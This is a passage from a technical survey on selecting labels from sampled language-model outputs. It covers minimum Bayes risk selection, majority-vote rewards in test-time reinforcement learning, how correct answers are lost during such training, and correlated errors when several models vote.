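where μ is the mean. The variance doesn't depend on h, so the best choice is the mean, which is 4. Ignoring the small spread within each peak, the average squared distance is 24 from there, compared with 40 from 0 and 60 from 10. Yet almost no sample is near 4. MBR has to choose an actual sample, so it takes one from the inner edge of a peak.

The result changes if the utility drops quickly to zero with distance. Samples from the other peak then contribute almost nothing, and the best choice is the middle of the larger peak.

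In the text example, a customer writes that a new router drops the connection every hour. The prompt's instructions are to reply with either troubleshooting steps or a draft email requesting a warranty replacement, but not both. The pool contains two sets of steps, three emails, and one reply that lists three quick fixes and then suggests a line to send to the store. MBR with BLEURT selects this mixed reply, which has something in common with all the others but is the only one that breaks the instruction. Using it as a training target would teach the student model to ignore the instruction.

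Eikema and colleagues point out that a compromise such as "either A or B" may be appropriate when the model is unsure which is right.

### Cluster optimality

To find out how often other kinds of answer affect the choice, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 pools in which they knew the kind of every answer. A 13-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, wrote 25 answers of each kind to a prompt. A thousand pools varied the purpose of a reply in a conversation (such as asking a question or making a commitment), a thousand varied its emotion, and a thousand varied the format, which was a sentence, a paragraph, a list or a table. The researchers then measured what they call cluster optimality:

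1. Run MBR on the whole pool and note the kind of answer that wins.
2. Run MBR again using only the answers of that kind.
3. Count a success if the same answer wins both times.

The answer that won in the full pool also won among answers of its own kind in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore as the utility and 48.3% with BLEURT. In the remaining cases, the presence of other kinds of answer changed which one won. For example, in one pool of replies about relatives who visit without warning, the winner was an angry reply whose speaker was "really frustrated", but among the angry replies alone, the winner was one whose speaker was "furious".

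An answer can fail this measure and still be good. When the prompt asked for the prime factors of 22, the two winners gave the same factors, and one added that 22 isn't prime. The model also wrote each answer to fit a single kind, so these pools should contain few outright mixtures like the router reply. Cluster optimality therefore measures how much the other kinds influence the choice, not how often MBR would select a harmful compromise in practice.

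### Keeping the kinds apart

Eikema and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest is a cut-off, which replaces any similarity score below a threshold with zero, so that very different answers no longer affect the ranking. Clustering sorts the answers into groups and runs MBR only within the largest. The remaining method, structure embeddings, multiplies each similarity score by a second one that measures whether the two answers are of the same kind. Clustering and structure embeddings both use an embedding model that the researchers finetuned on labelled answers. These are the gains in cluster optimality, in percentage points:

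| Remedy | With BERTScore | With BLEURT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off | 11.7 | 5.6 |
| Clustering | 37.3 | 27.7 |
| Structure embeddings | 38.7 | 29.3 |

Structure embeddings raised cluster optimality to about 0.75 with BERTScore and 0.78 with BLEURT. But this was a favourable test, because the embedding model had been trained on other pools with the same kinds of answer.

The researchers then applied the remedies to ordinary benchmarks without labels, using 30 samples per prompt and BERTScore as the utility. Prometheus judged the selected answers. On single-turn MT-Bench, the win rate against GPT-4o was 76.3% with standard MBR, 90.0% with the cut-off, 80.0% with clustering and 78.8% with structure embeddings. The benchmark has 80 questions, so the largest gain amounts to 11 more wins. On AlpacaEval, every method won 96% or 97% of the time against the much older text-davinci-003.

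It isn't clear that these gains come from avoiding compromises. The cut-off improved cluster optimality the least but gave the largest gain on single-turn MT-Bench. It did slightly worse than standard MBR on two-turn conversations. Eikema and colleagues also checked whether gains were larger on prompts with more varied answers and found no clear trend. All of these results come from selecting answers at test time, not from training a student on the selected answers.

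The pond pool shows how a cut-off can hurt. Standard MBR narrowly chose R1, a wrong answer, over F1, a right one, by 0.60 to 0.583. Setting similarity scores below 0.5 to zero widens the gap, with averages of 0.50 for R1 and 0.45 for F1. F1 loses more because more of its score came from low similarity to F3 and F4, the right answers in unusual words. Clustering would help only if it grouped answers by meaning. The four right answers would then form the largest group, and F1 or F2 would win. If it grouped them by wording, the three nearly identical wrong answers would probably form the largest group.

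Even perfect clustering discards valid answers. In the router example, Eikema and colleagues' method selects an email because there are three emails and only two sets of steps. This prevents the compromise, but it also rules out both sets of steps, which were just as acceptable. Over many prompts, the method consistently discards the less common kind of answer. Suppose a teacher writes an email in 75% of its replies to such requests and steps in the other 25%. In a pool of 30 replies, emails will be the largest group more than 99% of the time, so the training data for a student would contain almost no steps.

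Cluster optimality only measures whether the winner is the best answer of its own kind, so it can't detect this loss. The constructed pools also had equal numbers of every kind, so they don't show what happens to a smaller group. If the answers came from several teachers, the largest group might just reflect a formatting habit that most of the teachers share.

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, take less common kinds into account when selecting an answer. One of their tasks is tutoring, where good teachers may choose different strategies for the same student. Their rule compares each reply with the possible strategies instead of with other replies:

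y* = argmax over y of Σ u(y, ω) p(ω | x), summed over strategies ω

Here p is the estimated probability that a strategy suits the conversation x, and u is a score for how well the reply teaches and how well it fits that strategy. When there are only a few strategies, this method needs far fewer comparisons than ordinary MBR.

Daheim and Gurevych also tested a risk-averse rule, which picks the reply whose lowest grade across a set of plausible strategies is highest. For example, a specific reply might score 9 under a strategy with probability 0.7 and 2 under another with probability 0.3, while a bland reply scores 5 under both. Averaging favours the specific reply, by 6.9 to 5, but the risk-averse rule picks the bland one. They found that risk-averse rules can make results worse by favouring generic outputs, and that averaging tended to do better. These too are methods for choosing a single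 reply at test time, although the rarer strategies affect which one is chosen.

### Answers that no sample contained

In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) compute a new answer instead of selecting one from the pool. They convert each answer into a simpler structure, such as a set of facts, and then find the Bayes-optimal structure, the one with the lowest average distance from the sampled structures.

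When a question has several correct answers, each sample is represented as a set of items, and the distance between two sets is the number of items that appear in only one of them. We can then decide whether to include each item separately. If a fraction p of the samples contain an item, including it adds 1 − p to the average distance and leaving it out adds p. The best set therefore contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples.

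Suppose we ask a model three times which oceans border the United States. It names the Pacific and Atlantic, then the Pacific and Arctic, then the Atlantic and Arctic. Each ocean appears in two of the three answers, so the rule returns all three. This list is correct, though no sample contained it. Combining answers works here because the facts are compatible. Combining the router replies in the same way could produce the mixture that the prompt ruled out.

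Tomov and colleagues evaluated the method at test time with 20 samples per prompt. On questions with several answers, Gemma-3-4B's average distance from the correct set was 0.838 when they selected the best sampled answer by MBR and 0.729 when they computed a new one. The F1 score for overlap with the correct set rose only from 0.570 to 0.576. Computing a new answer had the largest advantage when the samples disagreed most.

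The rule drops any correct item that fewer than half of the samples contain. In an example from Tomov and colleagues, one sample names only the Pacific, another only the Atlantic and a third only the Indian Ocean. Each ocean appears in just a third of the samples, so the rule returns an empty set, although two of the samples were partly right. They regard this as a useful way for a model to abstain when uncertain. In training, it would mean losing both correct oceans or having no target at all.

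Another version keeps minority answers. Each sample is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, and the method averages these across samples, so an answer with a nonzero probability in only one sample still has some probability in the result. For Gemma-3-4B, the averaged distribution was closer to the reference distribution than the best sampled one, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 7.9 compared with 10.5.

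Most training pipelines would still need to turn the result back into text. For summaries, Tomov and colleagues extracted statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", kept those found in at least half of the samples, and combined them into a new summary. With Gemma-3-4B, the new summary scored 0.876 for factual consistency, compared with 0.849 for the best sampled summary. Using a language model to write the text would make the method similar to judge-based merging.

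Translation was harder because the structure was an embedding, which can't be directly read as a sentence. The best embedding was the average of the sampled embeddings, rescaled to length one. When the researchers needed text, they used the sampled translation closest to this vector. A translation's average cosine similarity to the pool equals the dot product of its embedding with the average embedding, so the closest sample is the one that ordinary MBR with cosine similarity would have selected.

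## Majority vote as the label a model trains on

MBR compares whole texts, so wording affects which answer it selects. A majority vote avoids this on questions with a short final answer that a script can extract, such as the number at the end of a maths solution. When developers use the vote to answer users at test time, it is called self-consistency. The method relies on a model's wrong solutions rarely reaching the same answer.

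The reasoning before the final answer can use any wording, because the vote counts only final answers. If the pond prompt had required the models to end with "rises", "falls" or "same", F3 and F4 would have counted as much as F1, and the right answer would have won 4 to 3. Requests without a short answer need a different method, such as a vote by similarity.

In all the training experiments below, one model learns from votes over its own answers. Votes across several models are possible too. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list a method called RLCCF that gives more weight to models whose own answers agree, although this doesn't remove mistakes that the models share. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.)

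### Votes that choose the training data

The simplest way to train on a vote is to keep the responses that reached the winning answer and fine-tune the model on them. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, use the losing responses as well. Their method, ScPO, builds a preference pair for each maths problem:

1. Sample eight solutions and count their final answers.
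2. Discard the problem if fewer than half of the solutions share the most common answer.
3. Take a random solution with the most common answer as the preferred one and a solution with the least common answer as the rejected one.
4. Give the pair the weight w = (V₊ − V₋)/8, where V₊ and V₋ are the votes for the two answers.

The loss adds a DPO term to a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred solution, and w multiplies both. Prasad and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for two rounds, adding problems that a model had written itself. These are the percentages of problems that each version solved with a single greedy answer (ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles):

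| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| Pairs chosen by a reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 | 11.3 (one round) |
| Fine-tuning on majority solutions | 56.7 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| ScPO | 63.9 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Pairs chosen with an answer key | 64.3 | 20.3 | – |

ScPO's accuracy came within a point of training with an answer key. Most of its advantage over plain fine-tuning seems to come from training on rejected solutions, since ScPO without the loss weights still reached 62.6% on GSM8K.

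At first, only about 600 of the 6,700 MATH training problems passed the filter in the second step. Loosening the filter didn't help. With a threshold of 50% of the votes, the preferred answer was right 57 percentage points more often than the rejected one, and the trained model scored 17.4 after one round. Lowering the threshold to 10% gave the pipeline 6,700 pairs, but the gap shrank to 18 points and the model scored 15.4. Raising it to 70% widened the gap to 68 points, but fewer than 700 pairs remained and the score fell to 14.8.

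Because of the weights, a wrong majority answer does more harm in training when more solutions agree on it. If seven of the eight solutions share a wrong answer and the eighth is right, the correct solution becomes the rejected one, and the pair gets a weight of 0.75. If the vote had been 5 to 3, the weight would have been only 0.25.

The second round raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K from 61.0 to 63.9, but the accuracy of an eight-way vote fell from 71.5 to 71.1. Prasad and colleagues think that training partly teaches the model to give the vote's result in a single answer. That is useful because a single answer takes one run instead of eight, but it doesn't require the model to solve any new problems.

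### Votes as rewards

ScPO collects its pairs once per round. In the TTRL method of Zuo and colleagues, the model takes a new vote over 64 solutions each time it meets a problem during training. If ŷᵢ is the final answer of solution i and y is the most common one, the reward is

R(ŷᵢ, y) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise

To save computation, the model trains on only 32 of the 64 solutions. The updated model then casts the next vote.

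The update usually follows an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each solution with the others from the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Whenever some solution gets a reward of 1, a reward of 0 is below the mean and gives a negative A, so training lowers the probability of solutions whose answers lost the vote.

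TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for American high-school students. The model's average over three maths benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 31.1 to 54.9, although its GPQA score fell from 29.1 to 27.7. A trained model's single answers can also become more accurate than its original majority vote. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers were more than 20 points more accurate after training than its original vote over 16 answers.

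Training on majority-vote labels works on AIME even though only 37% of the labels were right at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose 100 attempts contain 17 copies of one wrong answer, 5 correct answers and 78 other wrong answers that rarely repeat. The vote picks the popular wrong answer, and the 78 scattered attempts get a reward of 0, as they would with the correct label, so 78% of the rewards are right. But the other 22 matter most for this problem, because they make the popular wrong answer more likely and the correct answer less likely. Reward accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which answer the model will settle on.

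Part of the gain may also have little to do with better reasoning. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have hit the limit or failed to present its answer properly. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the early gains from this kind of reward to learning the output format.

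### How a right answer disappears

Each vote determines the next update, and each update changes the next vote. He and colleagues work out the effect for an idealised update with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous model. The update multiplies the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. For a losing answer, this means

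new odds = old odds × e^(−1/β)

Suppose that 45% of the samples give the right answer, the other 55% all give the same wrong answer, and β is 2. The factor is then 0.607. If the wrong answer wins every vote, the right answer's odds fall from 0.818 to 0.496, 0.301 and 0.183 over the first three updates, so its share falls to about 33%, 23% and 15%. After ten updates, its share is about half a percent.

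The right answer can recover early on. When it makes up 45% of the model's answers, it wins about one in five 64-sample votes, and each win raises its share again. At 33%, it wins fewer than one in a hundred.

Real training is slower than this for a given β, because one gradient step covers only part of the distance to the ideal update. Many TTRL runs also use no such penalty, so the calculation predicts the direction of the change better than its speed. The same arithmetic helps when the right answer starts with a 55% share, which then rises to about 67%, then 77%, then 85%. He et al. call the effect sharpening, because the model becomes more certain of the answer it already preferred.

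They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, using low entropy (higher confidence) as the reward instead of votes. Training switched the greedy answer between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, it strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong.

### What happened to individual problems

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL training. Averaged over three models and two benchmarks, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the models already solved 44.5% of the problems at the start, learned 0.7% and degraded on 21.6%. The differences between models were large, as the MATH-500 results show:

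| Model | Degraded | Learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9 | 89.1 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score across four benchmarks rose from 36.3 to 42.3. An average can rise even when the model gets worse at some problems, because a rise from 70% to 100% correct on one problem offsets a drop from 50% to 20% on another.

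Lin and colleagues count a problem as degraded if the share of correct responses was at least 50% over the first three checkpoints and had fallen by more than 20 points over the last five. A fall from 75% to 52% qualifies, although the right answer would still win the vote. The definition of "learned" is stricter, because the share has to rise from below 15% to at least 50%. An improvement from 20% to 90% doesn't count, and neither do gains that the model made before the first checkpoints. The headline ratio of 31 degraded problems for every one learned therefore makes TTRL look worse than a symmetrical definition would.

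For the Llama model on MATH-500, accuracy on its degraded problems nevertheless fell by 63 points on average, enough to turn many right majorities into wrong ones. But this is hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy of 52.1% in the table. Even if every other group of problems scored as high as its definition allows, a loss of that size would leave the model at about 45%. The two measurements may come from different checkpoints or samples. The 53.8% figure is better read as evidence of widespread damage in a weak model than as a precise estimate.

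The timing of the losses fits the odds calculation. Lin and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong or degrading on. The correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the last third. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window. They detect it without an answer key by measuring the flip rate, which is how often the winning answer changes from one step to the next. 41.1% of samples were correct while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% were correct after it collapsed. The flip rate also falls when the model settles on the right answer, so a low rate alone isn't a warning.

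### Fewer different answers

If right answers disappear from the pool, a model should do worse when it gets several attempts, even if its average attempt improves. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* by training Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on the AIME 2024 problems. On those problems, the accuracy of a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) fell from 32.4% to 16.7%.

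The two final scores are identical, so the extra attempts did not help. After training, the model solved five of the 30 problems every time and never solved the other 25. Before training, it could solve about ten of them at least occasionally. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with both scores ending at 20.0.

Larger training sets caused less extreme losses in pass@16. Training on MATH-500 raised the smaller model's pass@1 on that benchmark from 67.4 to 79.3 but lowered its pass@16 from 89.6 to 83.2. The 8-billion-parameter model's pass@16 rose slightly after the same training, from 91.5 to 91.9, so the loss isn't inevitable.

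A majority vote doesn't penalise unusual phrasing, but training on the vote can still make it rarer. In He and colleagues' idealised update, the different solutions that lead to the winning answer keep the same relative shares however long training lasts. In the real runs, however, responses became shorter and the model's next-token choices became more predictable.

Zhou and colleagues' method, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote but also rewards variety. Responses with the majority answer get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and those with a minority answer get one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward is higher when the response's reasoning differs more from that of the other responses, as measured by an embedding model. EVOL-RL also keeps the model's next-token choices more varied and allows larger updates towards rare responses that scored well.

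After training on AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 20.6 on pass@1 and 40.9 on pass@16. On AIME 2025, which it hadn't trained on, pass@16 was 42.0 with EVOL-RL and 18.5 with TTRL. Without the novelty reward, pass@16 on AIME 2024 was still 35.6, so the other two changes probably produced much of the improvement. But when the same model trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0.

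EVOL-RL never rewards a minority answer more than a majority one, so training still makes a correct answer with few votes less likely, though by a smaller amount if its reasoning is unusual.

Longer training on more problems can also cause a general collapse in accuracy. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority labels worked as well as correct ones. Later, the model's answers to the same problem increasingly matched each other while its accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more.

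One experiment trained the model on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model became more certain of its wrong answers to these problems, yet it improved on two other benchmarks, an improvement that correct labels can't explain. The paper suggests that training on so small a set changes the model only locally.

### What more samples can fix

Sampling more answers prevents wrong labels only if the model's most common answer is right. For a question with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of majority-vote labels, write the probability of a wrong label as

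U = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is 1 if the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong, and 0 if it is right. V is sampling noise, the chance that the vote picks the model's less likely answer. With m samples and a probability ρ that each one is correct,

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

so V shrinks quickly as m grows. A wrong label then becomes less likely when B is 0, where U equals V, but more likely when B is 1, where U equals 1 − V.

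A model with a firm misconception can produce the same lopsided vote as a model that knows the answer, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the votes alone. For this reason, Wang and colleagues try only to limit the damage from sampling noise. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, makes more cautious updates when the vote is close.

Wang and colleagues compared PC-Dr.DPO with three other label-free methods, including TTRL, on five models and six benchmarks. It matched or beat the best of the three in 24 of 30 cases, although in two of those every method collapsed. The largest differences came from other cases, where PC-Dr.DPO avoided collapse. On maths questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, TTRL cut a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. They scored the last checkpoint of each run instead of the best one, which is a fair test because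 a developer without labels can't tell when to stop training.

### Rewards for minority answers

One way to slow the loss of right answers is to stop treating every losing answer as equally wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single label discards the rest of the distribution, including correct answers that aren't the most frequent. It proves that majority rewards can't contain more information about the true rewards than the responses do. This upper limit doesn't show how much a better method could recover.

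Lin and colleagues built a practical version called TTRL-Guard. While the label for a problem keeps changing, the method gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes and scales down the reward for the winner. If a problem was once contested and one answer now dominates, the method usually skips it. The averages below cover four maths benchmarks:

| Model | TTRL | With minority rewards only | Full TTRL-Guard |
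| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 44.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard reduced the Llama model's share of degraded problems on MATH-500 from 53.8% to 24.0%, but raised the share of learned ones only from 0.2% to 0.8%. It seems to work mostly by preserving answers the model already had.

In the 45% example, the right answer would get some reward as long as the label kept flipping, but a right answer with 20% of the votes would get none. The method also doesn't distinguish a promising minority answer from a second popular mistake. Accuracy fell when Lin and colleagues raised the weight of the minority rewards above 0.3. They expect the method to help most when the model initially gets 30% to 70% of answers right.

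### Withholding weak labels

Another option is to assign no label when the vote is unconvincing. ScPO already does this by discarding problems, and GRPO gives a further reason to do it. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that if a fraction f of the responses gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, then each rewarded response has

A = √((1 − f)/f)

This is 0.33 when 90% of the responses agree and 3 when only 10% do. So training reinforces each response that gave the winning answer much more strongly when few responses agree, although that answer is then more likely to be wrong.

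Their method, SCRL, accepts the winning answer as a label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the 55-to-45 example, the lead is too small, so the wrong answer would get no positive label. In the five-answer pond pool, the wrong answer leads 60% to 40% and passes both tests.

SCRL can still learn from a problem without a positive label, because it also assigns negative ones. An answer gets a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and the model was at least as uncertain as average while generating it, as measured by its next-token probabilities. The second condition is meant to protect rare answers that might be right. A correct answer could still get a negative label if the reasoning behind it is unfamiliar, since the model may well be less certain when generating it.

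With 64 samples per problem, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks to 49.3, compared with 41.4 for TTRL. Most of that difference comes from one benchmark, Minerva, on which TTRL broke down and SCRL scored 32.3 points higher. SCRL's average advantage on the other four was 1.9 points. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, its average advantage over all five benchmarks was 0.7 points, and it scored lower than TTRL on Minerva.

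### Checking answers with tools

None of these methods can overturn a large wrong majority, because they use only the model's own responses and probabilities. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add evidence from outside the pool. In their method, T³RL, a second language model acts as a verifier. It translates each solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's final answer. A solution that passes gets ω votes instead of one:

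label = argmax over a of Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[answer i is a], with wᵢ = ω if solution i passes and 1 otherwise

A program could check the five answers in the pond pool by calculating how much water the rock displaces in the boat and on the bottom. If F1 and F3 pass, the three wrong answers fail, and each passing answer counts as ω = 2 votes, the right answer wins by 4 votes to 3. In a pool of 64 with only two right solutions, the same weight would not change the result.

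The gains over TTRL were modest but appeared on every model and benchmark in the main tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8 to 20.8 on AIME 2024 and from 73.0 to 74.6 on MATH-500. Within MATH-500, the advantage was 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2.0 on the hardest. This would be expected if the tool mainly corrects wrong majorities, since Liao and colleagues found these to be much more common on harder benchmarks. The AIME result is less certain than it looks, because five points on 30 problems is one or two extra solutions.

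Liao and colleagues also tested the method on logic puzzles, using a logic solver in place of Python. The method needs something to execute, which a request for advice rarely provides. Even in maths, the verifier has to write the program, so it can repeat the model's mistake in the check.

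## Shared mistakes among different models

A vote over one model's answers repeats that model's misconceptions. Voting across several models should help if they make different mistakes, and how often they do depends heavily on the subject. Nearly all the evidence comes from choosing answers at test time, and only one of the experiments below also trained student models on the votes.

### The jury calculation

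Suppose seven voters answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least four voters are:

P = Σ C(7, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4⁷⁻ᵏ for k = 4 to 7 = 0.290 + 0.261 + 0.131 + 0.028 = 0.71

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 71%. If the seven voters always agree, it stays at 60%.

Voters who only sometimes agree can do almost as badly. Suppose that each of seven voters is right 90% of the time on the easier 60% of questions, and 15% of the time on the rest. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, and so is the majority, because voting removes almost all the errors on the easy questions but adds errors on the hard ones. The correlation between two voters' errors is 0.56 in this example, but that correlation doesn't determine the majority's accuracy. It would be the same if all seven copied a single answer on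 56% of the questions and voted independently on the others, and the majority would then be right 65% of the time.

The number of possible answers also affects how often voting picks the right one. If seven independent voters are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only 29% of the time. But if the question has so many possible answers that no two voters give the same wrong one, two right votes are enough to win, and the vote is right 84% of the time.

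Researchers sometimes express the overlap as an effective number of independent votes. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judge models, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

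### Polling five models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether a vote can replace an answer key. They polled five open models from three families: Gemma-3-4B, two GPT-oss models and two Qwen models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. All the questions had two possible answers. BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training data ended) supplied 100 questions each, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, supplied 35.

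The researchers compared majority vote with four other rules. One takes the answer with the highest self-reported confidence, another weights each vote by confidence, and a third weights each vote by how popular the model predicts the answer will be. The last, the Surprisingly Popular rule, comes from research on human crowds and selects the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

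Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say yes. Those who say yes expect 95% of people to agree with them. The 20% who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect 80% of people to say yes. On average, people predict that 92% will say yes, but only 80% do, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. The rule works here because the informed minority knows that most people will be wrong.

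No rule consistently beat a single answer from the models. On the forecasting questions, every rule did about as well as guessing. On BoolQ, a majority vote over GPT-oss-20B's own answers raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%, but the same procedure left GPT-oss-120B's accuracy at 80%.

The Com2Sense results are harder to trust. GPT-oss-120B's single answers were right 65.0% of the time, but its majority vote was right only 41.2% of the time. For both figures to hold, the right answer must have averaged at least 40% of the votes on questions where the majority was wrong. Yet changing the sampling temperature changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases, which is surprising if so many votes were close. The two accuracy figures may not be directly comparable.

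Weighting by confidence raised GPT-oss-120B's BoolQ score from 80.0% to 84.0%, but lowered Qwen3-32B's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 25.1% to 17.3%. There were too few questions for either change to be strong evidence alone. More generally, the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. They were much better at predicting each other's answers. When asked what percentage of language models would answer yes, they gave predictions close to the actual vote shares. Weighting votes by confidence or expected popularity therefore mostly adds more weight to the consensus.

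The Surprisingly Popular rule did so badly on Humanity's Last Exam that its opposite was right 80% of the time. On the other benchmarks, reversing the rule gave results near chance, so a developer would need an answer key to know when to reverse it. The exam's makers also screened out questions that leading models could already answer, so some of the below-chance performance comes from how they chose the questions.

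### Agreement without a right answer

Models might agree on wrong answers because they learned the same false facts. To look for other causes, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked models to choose A, B, C or D after reading each one. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more than chance predicts, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa discounts the agreement that arises when two models prefer the same letter, so some models must react to the strings themselves in similar ways. The test doesn't measure how much these shared reactions matter when a question has a correct answer.

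Different models can make nearly identical mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. It also reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so choosing more accurate teachers may not make their errors more independent.

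Choosing models from different families helps less than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they jointly accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. The measured results were similar. For one kind of classifier that reads the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell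 only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, joint acceptance rose slightly.

### Where voting across models helps

Models that get a yes-or-no question wrong all give the same answer, whereas wrong answers to competition maths problems can differ. In this respect, yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for a vote, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable.

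Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested a panel of four models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Qwen generated 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Self-consistency picked the most common answer among the 12. The panel method had each of the four models solve the problem once and picked the candidate whose answer had the most support among them. These are the percentages of problems solved:

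| Selection method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-consistency | 36.7 | 95.2 | 33.3 |
| Four-model panel | 56.7 | 96.6 | 35.9 |
| Any correct candidate | 56.7 | 98.6 | 53.0 |

The AIME gain is six problems out of 30. Some of it probably comes from adding stronger models, not just different ones, because removing Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel improved a direct vote on AIME 2024. Liu therefore also compared panels with the same average member accuracy. Using different models instead of repeated samples from one still raised accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but hardly at all on AIME 2025 or GPQA.

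Error correlations averaged 0.68 between samples from the same model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. The panel had no answer key or proof checker, so these results are also evidence against the view of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that voting works in maths only because a checker can filter the answers.

Adding votes from a weaker model can also improve accuracy. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated how majority voting would perform with unlimited samples. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B alone reached 90.0%. Drawing 30% of the votes from Phi-4-reasoning, which reached 83.3% alone, raised the result to 93.3%.

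The whole gain comes from Problem 30, where the right answer was 240. GPT-OSS-20B gave that answer in 14 of 85 attempts but more often answered 188. Phi-4-reasoning gave it in 48 of 160 attempts, more often than any other answer, and adding those votes made 240 the winning answer. Combining the two models' votes could not help on Problem 15, because neither model found the right answer in a combined 245 attempts, and both most often answered 147.

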